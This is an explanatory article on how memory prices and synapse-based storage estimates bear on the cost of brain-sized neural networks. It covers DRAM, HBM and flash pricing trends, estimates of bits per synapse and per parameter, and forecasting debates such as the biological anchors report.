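# Memory hardware costs and the price of brain-sized parameter counts

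## Bits, parameters and how memory prices are measured

An artificial neural network consists mostly of learned numbers, which a computer must hold in memory, so the price of memory puts a lower limit on what a large network costs. Since the 1990s, some forecasters of artificial intelligence have counted the synapses (the connections between neurons) in a human brain, allotted each a byte or so, and extended the historical fall in memory prices to estimate when that many bytes will become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, one of the best-known forecasts of this kind, predicted that the necessary hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

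All such forecasts estimate when the memory to hold a brain-sized network will become cheap, assuming that the network needs about as many parameters as a brain has synapses. It is far from obvious that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. The estimated date also depends on some arithmetic and on price records, which need careful interpretation.

### From bits to terabytes

A bit is a single binary digit, 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 different values. A parameter, or weight, is one learned number in a neural network: training adjusts it, and afterwards it normally stays fixed while people use the model. The storage a model needs is then

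storage in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Most current models use 4 to 16 bits per parameter. Engineers often round the weights to fewer bits after training, which saves memory and usually costs some accuracy. With a terabyte (TB) as 10^12 bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), the formula gives:

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (10^12) | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
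| 100 trillion (10^14) | 200 TB | 100 TB | 50 TB |

The 100-terabyte target, which assumes 100 trillion parameters at one byte each, is a convenient yardstick that goes back to Moravec (1998). In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he argued that most of the brain's memory is stored in the synapses, and that molecular adjustments let each synapse take a number of distinguishable states, "lets say one byte's worth". A brain with 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The byte was plainly a round guess, and the synapse count was partly one too. Estimates usually run from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which puts the target at the low end.

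A byte per synapse also stores only the strength of the connection. In an ordinary network layer the weights form a grid, and each weight's position shows which two units it connects. A brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so a faithful copy has to record where each connection leads. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute allowed eight bytes per connection for a network of spiking neurons, four of them for the wiring. The 100-terabyte target therefore applies to a network with as many weights as a brain has synapses, and a copy of a particular brain would need more.

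The target of 100 terabytes is 100,000 gigabytes, so it costs $1 million at $10 per gigabyte and $1,000 at one cent per gigabyte.

### Kinds of memory

Which memory, though? Computers use several kinds, and as a rule the faster ones cost more per bit.

The fastest memory is SRAM, which sits on the processor chip itself. It typically uses six transistors per bit, so it takes up a lot of expensive silicon. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without any other memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that language models soon outgrew these chips and both companies had to add external DRAM.

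DRAM is the working memory of ordinary computers. It stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the circuit has to refresh it constantly, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cell, but manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and place the stack right beside an AI processor, with 2,048 data pins in the newest generation. This design makes HBM much faster than a standard module at delivering data in bulk, and normally more expensive.

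NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power and costs less per bit than DRAM. It also responds far more slowly, delivers data in pages of thousands of bytes, and wears out after many rewrites. Hard disks are the least expensive per bit of the three and also the slowest, since a mechanical arm must move to the right track of a spinning platter before it can read anything.

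The usual order of memory types by price can shift with the market. In October 2025 the market research firm TrendForce expected standard DDR5, the current generation of DRAM modules, to become more profitable for its makers than HBM3e in 2026 (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025).

Running a model takes bandwidth, the amount of data a memory can deliver per second, as well as enough capacity to store the model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights again for every token. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for three devices show how much bandwidth matters. The last two columns are calculated by dividing their figures.

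| Device | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read it through once | Devices for 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds | about 2,100 |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | about 1,600 |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | about 25 |

Twenty-five flash cards would hold 100 trillion one-byte parameters. If the model uses all its weights for every token and the devices work in parallel, the cards would produce one token every 17 minutes. The HBM system could produce about 34 tokens a second, but it needs about 2,100 stacks, plus the processors they attach to.

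Engineers can reduce the amount of reading needed per token. They can process many users' requests together, so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each user. They can also build a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many blocks of which each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts. The machine must still hold every expert, so the capacity in the storage table stays the same. Memory must also hold a running model's intermediate results for the text so far, in a key-value cache that Ma and Patterson note grows with the length of the text. A forecast based on the price of disk space and one based on the price of HBM may cover the same number of bytes but describe very different machines.

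### Decade time

Memory prices have fallen through so many powers of ten that an ordinary chart of them shows a cliff followed by a flat line. Analysts plot the logarithm of the price instead. A price that drops by the same percentage every year then makes a straight line, and a standard fitting procedure finds the line that passes closest to the data points. The slope can go by several names. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap used the decade time, D, the number of years in which capacity per dollar grows tenfold. If P(t₀) is the price per gigabyte in a starting year t₀, the price in year t is

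P(t) = P(t₀) × 10^(−(t − t₀)/D)

Each year the capacity that a dollar buys grows by the factor 10^(1/D), and the price per gigabyte shrinks by the same factor.

If D is 4.8 years, the roadmap's figure for RAM, the amount of memory a dollar buys grows each year by a factor of 10^(1/4.8), or about 1.62. The price of a given amount falls to 1/1.62 of its former level, a drop of about 38% a year. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, a 2020 analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, gives a D of 14 years for the period since 2010. At that rate, the yearly factor is 10^(1/14), or about 1.18, and the price falls by only 15% a year.

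The difference between the two rates is much larger over a long forecast than over a single year. If D is the decade time, a price takes D × log₁₀(R) years to fall by a factor of R. A fall from $10 per gigabyte to one cent, a factor of 1,000, therefore takes three decade times, which is 14.4 years at the faster rate and 42 at the slower. The roadmap uses the same calculation in reverse. Its dates assume a budget of $1 million, and it subtracts 14.4 years for a project that can spend $1 billion.

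Under this formula, if the true number of synapses is ten times the assumed one, the date moves later by exactly one decade time, D. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years, so exact numbers are unnecessary. That is right as long as D stays near five years. If D is 14 years, the usual tenfold uncertainty about the synapse count shifts the date by 14 years, and the value of D becomes the main concern.

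One can fit a decade time, the number of years a tenfold improvement takes, to speed as well as to price. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap found decade times for access of 18.9 years for RAM and 29.3 years for disks, though the disk figure came from rather few data points. For capacity per dollar, the decade times were 4.8 years for RAM and 3.5 years for disks. Capacity was improving faster than access, and the roadmap warned that a pass through everything in memory would take longer and longer.

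### What distorts a price series

The fitted value of D depends heavily on which years are included. In the main series of the AI Impacts analysis, D is 5.1 years for the whole period from 1957 and 14 years for the period after 2010. A single line through all the points hides this slowdown. The last year of a series can also matter a good deal. In August 2026 TechSpot reported a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024. A fivefold rise cancels 0.7D years of progress, or a little over three years at D = 4.8 and almost ten at D = 14.

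The product being priced also changes over time. Most long price series rely on John C. McCallum, a retired computer scientist who collected advertised memory prices for decades. The first entry in his memory table, which Ma and Patterson reprint, is one byte of transistor flip-flops at $392 in 1957. That scales to $411 billion per gigabyte, but nobody ever paid that price, and flip-flops are not DRAM. His flash record, which Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024) republishes, covers the cheapest USB sticks from 2003 to 2017. It ends there because solid-state drives had become a better guide to prices.

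Because of inflation, prices fall more slowly in nominal dollars (the sums people actually paid) than in constant dollars. The difference is small when prices drop by 38% a year. With general inflation at 2.5%, a D of 4.8 years in constant dollars becomes about 5.1 in nominal dollars, while at the slower rate a D of 14 years becomes about 16.5. Two inflation-adjusted series may also differ because they use different base years. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) uses 2020 dollars, while Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that continues McCallum's work, offers both nominal and 2024 dollars.

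McCallum generally recorded the lowest price he could find, and Stanford uses the cheapest listed retail item each month. Such figures are more useful to a hobbyist looking for the lowest price than to an industry. AI Impacts compared McCallum's DRAM prices with a series of average prices from the consultancy Objective Analysis. The two agreed fairly well over the long run, with yearly falls of 36% and 33% respectively. After 2010 the yearly falls were 15% and 12%, equivalent to a tenfold fall in 14 years and 18.5 years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI Impacts read the Objective Analysis prices off a published graph and could not rule out that both series drew on the same data.

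Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the memory makers, usually for a quarter, instead of paying retail prices, and even contract prices differ from buyer to buyer. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) describes multi-year agreements that limit what suppliers can charge several American cloud companies. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reported that such caps covered nearly half of purchases for the fourth quarter of 2026. The same article gave forecasts that contract prices would rise that quarter by 10–15% for conventional DRAM and by 15–20% with HBM included, so a figure for "DRAM prices" depends on whether it counts HBM.

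The memory trade often quotes prices per gigabit, which is an eighth of a gigabyte. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites an average of $1.90 per gigabit across all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 per gigabyte. It also cites a September contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, or $24 per gigabyte. Confusing bits with bytes changes a price by a factor of eight, which shifts a forecast by about nine-tenths of the time prices take to fall tenfold. The difference between binary and decimal megabytes matters much less, leaving a mismatch of about 2.4% in Stanford's version of McCallum's memory data.

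HBM has no public price because its makers sell it to accelerator companies under confidential contracts. Stanford therefore relies on analysts' estimates, which can span a wide range. TrendForce, for example, estimates that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Finally, denser memory is not always cheaper per bit. Engineers measure progress by density, the number of bits that fit on a chip or in a package, and for a long time buyers could assume that prices would fall as density rose. "Historically, it has always been you get more memory for the same money," Shih, who teaches supply chain strategy at Harvard Business School, told Fortune (2026). But the price per bit falls only if the manufacturing cost rises less than the capacity and the seller passes on the saving. HBM is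 a clear exception to the historical pattern. Its maximum capacity per stack doubled between the 2022 and 2023 generations, yet Ma and Patterson show its price per gigabyte rising to 1.35 times its former level between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the difficulty of making denser chips and stacking more of them. (They cite a bank report from 2024, so the end of that series was presumably a projection.) Standard DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 of its 2022 price by 2025. Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long term, despite the 2026 surge that raised the prices of all kinds of memory.

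## Synapse counts as a measure of model size

The full calculation behind the 100-terabyte target is

storage in bytes = neurons × synapses per neuron × bits per synapse ÷ 8

Forecasters usually assume that a human brain has 10^10 to 10^11 neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synapses. These totals are extrapolated from small samples of tissue. At 10^14 synapses, each bit stored per synapse requires 12.5 terabytes of memory.

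The number of bits per synapse is much less certain than the number of synapses. Authors also disagree about whether to include the wiring.

### Estimates from 10^9 to 2 × 10^16 bits

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collects a dozen estimates of the brain's memory. The lowest, from the psychologist Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), is based on memory experiments rather than synapse counts. Cherniak, Moravec, Dix and Fiala started from synapses, and John von Neumann started from nerve impulses. The last column below converts the estimates from bits to bytes.

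| Estimate | What it covers | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What a person retains from experience | 1.5 × 10^9 (10^9 allowing for loss) | 125–190 megabytes |
| Cherniak (1990) | 10^13 synapses, one bit each | 10^13 | 1.25 TB |
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 synapses, one byte each | 8 × 10^14 | 100 TB |
| Dix (2005) | 10^14 synapses, structure included | 4 × 10^15 | 500 TB |
| Fiala (2007) | 10^14 synapses, structure included | 2 × 10^16 | 2,500 TB |
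| Von Neumann (1958) | Every nerve impulse in a lifetime | 10^20 | 12.5 million TB |

Fiala's figure is more than ten million times Landauer's, and most of the difference comes from what each author chose to count. Fiala allowed 128 bits per synapse: 48 to identify the synapse, 36 to identify each of the two neurons it connects, and 8 for its state. Addresses take up 120 of these bits. Without them, Fiala's inputs give 8 × 10^14 bits, exactly the 100-terabyte target. The addresses account for a factor of 16 and the eight bits of state for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of about 100,000 arises because Landauer's 10^9 bits, spread over 10^14 synapses, come to one bit for every 100,000 synapses.

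Some totals in the collection don't match their inputs. Fiala's inputs multiply to 1.3 × 10^16 bits, slightly less than the printed total, and Leitl's give about a tenth of the printed 5 × 10^15 bits. An unattributed row for a detailed electrical model of every neuron lists 1.12 × 10^28 bits, presumably a misprint, since its inputs give 1.12 × 10^17. These discrepancies don't change the overall conclusion, but forecasters should redo the multiplication before using a number from the table.

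A copy of a particular brain has to include the wiring, but this can take fewer than 120 bits per synapse. A more compact format would list synapses under the neuron that sends the signal, so each entry would hold only the 36-bit address of the receiving neuron and 8 bits of state. At 10^14 synapses, this takes 550 terabytes, close to Dix's figure. Leitl noted that compression could probably shrink such data further. A more exact copy would take more storage. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes three levels of detail: the connections alone, the connections with the coordinates of each contact, and the connections with both the coordinates and the size of each contact.

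There is less reason to store the wiring if a machine only has to be as capable as a brain, but there is still some reason. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones as they learn, so some of what an animal knows may be stored in the locations of its synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper bound on the information stored in a synapse's strength or location. Choosing one item out of n takes at most log₂ n bits, so a synapse with 26 possible strengths can hold up to 4.7 bits in its strength, and one that could have grown toward any of 1,000 targets can hold up to 10 bits in its location. These limits assume an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A living network has to retrieve the information through the firing of its neurons and may recover much less.

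### What people demonstrably remember

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer measured the information people retain. In experiments by Landauer and others, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often multiple-choice, in which even a vague memory would help. The experimenters often also tested people who had never seen the material, to find out how many answers came from guessing. Landauer divided the information retained by the time spent studying and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

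At that rate, 1.5 × 10^9 bits takes about 36 years of sixteen-hour days. Merkle considered the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. He still preferred it to synapse counts because the brain is highly redundant and not all of its synapses necessarily contribute to memory.

That is a fair objection to counting synapses, but Landauer's number cannot replace the count as a measure of machine size. His experiments did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle pointed out. They also tested people who could already see, hear and understand language, so whatever the brain stores to do those things was in place before the experiments began. Landauer (1988) stated this limit in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. In the 1986 paper he had speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because their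 "hardware" capacity greatly exceeds what the facts require.

### How many bits a synapse holds

Theoretical estimates of the information stored per synapse were low before anyone had measured it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite models of associative memory in which a network stores slightly under one bit per synapse, and a model of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, that reaches 0.25 bits. Geometrical arguments gave 3 to 5 bits. For 10^14 synapses, these estimates imply a total of about 3 to 63 terabytes.

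The best-known measurement comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Salk Institute and the University of Texas. The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. Most of the synapses in this tissue sit on spines, small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches (dendrites), and larger spine heads go with stronger synapses. The team measured the 287 spines completely inside the block and found that the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

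To turn a range of sizes into bits, the researchers needed to know how precisely the brain sets each size. They estimated this from cases where one axon, the sending fibre of a neuron, makes two contacts with the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals on the same stretch of the same neuron, so any difference in size should reflect imprecision. They found ten such pairs in the block and added seven from two other rats. The two heads in each pair were nearly identical in size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39.

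They then worked out how many sizes would fit into the range if an observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception:

number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold. With 26 sizes, the estimated storage capacity of a synapse is at least 4.7 bits, since log₂ 26 is about 4.7. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

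Bartol and colleagues measured the head volumes and the close match within pairs, and inferred the 26 levels from them. The inference requires that head volume stands for strength, that 17 pairs represent the precision of all the other synapses, and that the rest of the brain can use such fine differences. Their own paper gives a reason for caution about the last assumption, because a synapse often fails to release its signalling chemical when an impulse arrives. They calculated that at a release probability of 10%, averaging the noise down to the observed precision would take 1,306 impulses, or nearly 22 minutes at one impulse per second, so a single impulse is not enough to read out 4.7 bits.

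Members of the same group later revised the calculation in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spine heads from the same block of tissue into non-overlapping bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and got 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If synapses used all 24 equally often, each would carry 4.59 bits, but the actual distribution gave 4.1. The older method was very sensitive to extreme values. Adding a single large spine from an earlier dataset raised the older method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

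Their coefficient of variation for the pairs was also higher, at 0.12. Much of the increase probably comes from a different formula for the standard deviation of two values, which alone multiplies the result by 1.41. Using 0.12 in the 2015 equation lowers the count to about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits, so the two methods agree reasonably well for this piece of tissue.

Other tissue gives lower values. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) reports 6.5 distinct synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits, in a neighbouring part of the rat hippocampus. The count was 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits, half an hour after the researchers induced long-term potentiation, a lasting change in synaptic strength that follows intense stimulation. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports that the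 binning method gives only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, for the unstimulated tissue.

These results range from 2 to 4.7 bits, which for 10^14 synapses means 25 to 59 terabytes. Moravec's estimate of one byte was therefore reasonable, though high. But all the measurements come from the rat hippocampus, and no one knows how well they apply to the human cortex. The multiplication also treats every synapse as independent, although the second synapse in a matched pair stores almost nothing that the first does not. However, Samavat and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because chemical changes inside a synapse might hold information that its size does not reflect.

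Popular accounts claimed more than the data supported. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity at about a quadrillion bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that would require 1.7 × 10^15 synapses. The same article mentions 100 billion neurons with 1,000 or more connections each, and exactly 1,000 connections per neuron would give a capacity of 59 terabytes. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* uses a range of 10 to 100 terabytes, which fits the measurements better.

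### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers can more directly determine how much of a parameter's 4 to 16 bits a trained network uses than how much information a synapse stores, because they control all the data the network receives.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random data. They drew each token from 2,048 possibilities, so a token holds 11 bits and a 64-token sequence holds 704. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits are needed to encode it with the model, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised information. They then enlarged the dataset until the total memorised stopped growing.

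The amount the models memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and capacity rose almost in proportion to size. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity. Morris and colleagues describe their values as lower bounds, because training does not necessarily find the best possible weights.

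The constant varies between set-ups. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for models that learned synthetic facts after 1,000 exposures to each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits in an experiment with random labels. For adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter with one base model. This is also a lower bound, since training stopped after 16,000 steps. All these results are well below the 16 bits a parameter commonly occupies.

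The 3.6 bits of a parameter and the 4.7 bits of a synapse measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that one is worth about as much as the other. Bartol and colleagues estimated how many states of a synapse an observer with a microscope could distinguish. The corresponding figure for a parameter is the size of its number format, 4 to 16 bits. Morris and colleagues measured how much information a whole network could reproduce. The nearest equivalent for synapses comes from theoretical work on associative memory, which gives 0.25 to 1 bit per synapse.

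The choice matters when converting synapses into parameters. At just under one bit retrieved per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, 10^14 synapses correspond to about 28 trillion parameters. The Purkinje figure gives 7 trillion. Someone who ignored the difference between the two kinds of measurement might use 4.7 bits per synapse and 2 bits per parameter, which gives 235 trillion. Little evidence supports any of these conversions.

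They also all assume that the purpose of synapses is to store information. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. It is also about nine times what Landauer's subjects would retain by middle age. Yet models of that size fall well short of an educated adult at many tasks, so the capacity to store facts must be a poor guide to ability in both networks and brains.

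When Morris and colleagues switched from random data to real text, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, the models began to learn general patterns that apply to many passages. Commercial models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that text.

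### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most influential recent attempt to derive a model's size from the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra needed to know how large such a system would be to estimate how much computation it would take to train.

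She started from the brain's computing speed rather than simply equating parameters with synapses. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had suggested a speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and she allowed for artificial networks being roughly ten times less efficient. She then converted operations into parameters using the number of operations existing networks perform per parameter. Her central estimate was a few hundred trillion parameters, somewhat above the common yardstick of 100 trillion. The synapse count still matters, because one of Carlsmith's main methods multiplied the number of synapses by how often they receive impulses and by the operations each impulse requires.

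In Cotra's model, a larger network also needs more training data, so the parameter count affects the cost of training both directly and through the amount of data. The report included an alternative that set the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. The two biological analogies gave sizes that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so Cotra spread her probability over several anchors.

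Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer little about what one needs from what the other consumes. Better algorithms can replace a great deal of hardware, and no one can work out how much by studying a brain. He compared the report with Moravec's forecasts, which had used similar reasoning decades earlier.

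Cotra also revised her views in a 2022 update, moving her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her reasons was that a system that can automate AI research might be transformative without matching people at everything else. This weakens the link between transformative AI and brain-sized models, since a machine for one kind of work doesn't obviously need a whole brain's worth of parameters.

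### Total and active parameters in current models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the models' sizes. Most of the big ones are mixtures of experts, so they have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the smaller number active for any one token. The figures below are the developers' own, for some releases current in 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Total as a share of 100 trillion |
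|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5 billion | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Zhipu AI | 744 billion | 40 billion | 0.7% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their leading closed models, and the figures in circulation are guesses or leaks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to infer a model's parameter count from how many facts it can recall. The method makes sense if knowledge grows steadily with size, but recall also depends on training, so such estimates can only be rough.

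A model's total parameter count sets the amount of memory it needs and largely determines how much it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their capacity for facts was only 1.3 times smaller than the standard rule for ordinary models would give. The number of active parameters mainly determines how much arithmetic and memory reading each token requires. If the subject is storage, a comparison with synapses should therefore use the total. Comparing the active parameters of Kimi K2 with all the synapses in a brain makes the gap look about 30 times larger than it is.

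Even by total parameter count, these models are at least a hundred times smaller than the 100-terabyte target, and they already do much expert work, such as programming and answering graduate-level science questions. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems for V3.2-Speciale, a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3. The result is the company's own, and mathematics with checkable answers suits this kind of training particularly well. Still, a forecaster who expected expert-level mathematics to require as many weights as a brain has synapses would have predicted it too late.

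One reason for the mismatch is that a weight does a different job from a synapse. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, and many image networks apply one small filter across the whole picture. The brain cannot reuse its synapses this way and needs separate ones for each part of the visual field, so one weight can do the work of many synapses. In other respects a synapse does more than a weight. Samavat and colleagues list several quantities that make up its strength, including the chance that it releases neurotransmitter, the number of receptors on the receiving neuron, and short-term changes during a burst of impulses. A synapse also keeps changing while the brain is in use, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

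Training matters at least as much as size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared two of the company's models trained with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and Gopher 280 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on most tests. The number of times each fact appears in the training data also matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, if each appeared 100 times. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to facts that appear 1,000 times.

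One byte is a sensible size for a parameter, based on the results in *Physics of Language Models*. In that paper, rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity for facts, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A hundred terabytes could thus hold 100 trillion 8-bit parameters with 200 trillion bits of knowledge, or 200 trillion 4-bit parameters with only 140 trillion bits. The loss at 4 bits would probably be smaller with better rounding methods, or in a model that is not already full of facts.

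### The synapse count as an upper bound

Defenders of brain-based estimates can accept most of this. They reply that the synapse count was meant as an upper limit on what may be needed, not as a prediction of what a network of a given size can do. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so a machine that reproduces everything relevant in it should be enough, even if engineers find a design that needs fewer parameters. On this view, a capable model with one trillion parameters does not contradict the estimate.

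Sandberg and Bostrom make the most careful version of the argument. They suggest that one could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, given a database of its low-level details and the rules by which they change. The storage requirement would then depend on the level of detail needed, not on progress in AI. Their estimates range from thousands of terabytes for a network of spiking neurons to a billion terabytes if the arrangement of proteins inside each cell matters.

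The 100-terabyte target is an upper bound only if synaptic strengths capture what matters and the wiring is either stored separately or unnecessary in an artificial design. Someone must also know how to set 10^14 weights to useful values, and more memory does not solve that problem. Merkle made a similar point in 1988, when he wrote that hardware little better than that of the time might be sufficient "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware."

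## The price of DRAM from 1957 to 2026

DRAM has mostly set the memory price that matters for a network that has to run at a useful speed. The price of DRAM fell rapidly for half a century, but the decline slowed sharply around 2010, and in late 2025 prices began to climb steeply. In September 2025 one buyer paid $86 for 32 GB of memory. By late November 2026 the average American price for 32 GB was about $675.

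### The slowdown after 2010

In McCallum's data on advertised prices from 1957 to 2018, which AI Impacts converted to 2020 dollars, memory prices fell by about 36% a year, or tenfold in 5.1 years. Average prices from the consultancy Objective Analysis for 1991 to 2019 took 5.8 years to fall tenfold, though AI Impacts had no evidence on whether this data was trustworthy. In both series, the amount of memory a dollar buys doubled every 1.5 to 1.7 years. This is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI Impacts thought smaller, cheaper transistors might explain the fall in memory prices but did not look into it.

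From 2010 to 2019, McCallum's prices fell by only 15% a year. At the earlier rate of 36% a year, the price would have fallen to about one fifty-fifth of its 2010 level by 2019. It fell to a little under a quarter, so memory cost about 13 times what the old trend implied.

Eight or nine years is a short period for fitting a trend to a market with such large price cycles, and McCallum's data ended in 2018, near the top of one. In TrendForce's contract price series, a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which holds one gigabyte, cost about $8.20 in September 2018 and about $2.80 at the end of 2019. A trend line that stops in 2018 therefore makes the decline look slower than it was.

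Comparing one low point with the next avoids this problem. The same chip fell to about $1.30 in the late summer of 2023, recovered to about $2.10 in 2024 and was back at $1.35 in the winter of 2024–25. From the end of 2019, its price fell about 19% a year to the 2023 low (23% after inflation), or 13% a year to the later low (17% after inflation). Both rates are well below the old 36%, so there was a slowdown even without counting the 2018 peak. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, followed a similar path. The blogger ksec wrote in *DRAM Prices Hit Historic Low* that the lowest spot price in ten years had been $2.80 until November 2019, when it fell to $2.60. It did not drop below $2 until December 2022.

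### Why DRAM cells are hard to shrink

A DRAM cell consists of one transistor and one capacitor, a design that Robert Dennard of IBM invented in the 1960s. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bit line, a long wire that serves many cells. To read a cell, the chip sets the bit line to half the supply voltage V and then closes the switch. Charge flows between the capacitor and the wire, and the voltage on the wire shifts by

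shift = (V ÷ 2) × C_cell ÷ (C_cell + C_line)

where C_cell and C_line are the capacitances of the cell and the wire, meaning the charge each holds per volt. Take a supply of 1.1 volts, a cell of 10 femtofarads and a line of 40, which are round numbers of about the right size for current chips. The shift is then 0.11 volts, up for a 1 and down for a 0. An amplifier at the end of the line detects the shift and drives the line to full voltage. This also restores the capacitor's charge, which reading disturbs.

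The capacitor is the difficult part to shrink because it has to keep nearly the same capacitance in less space. If C_cell fell to 5 femtofarads in this example, the shift would drop to 0.06 volts, and small differences between amplifiers would start to cause errors. A smaller charge also leaks away sooner. The 10-femtofarad cell holds only about 70,000 electrons when full, and the chip already has to refresh it every few hundredths of a second.

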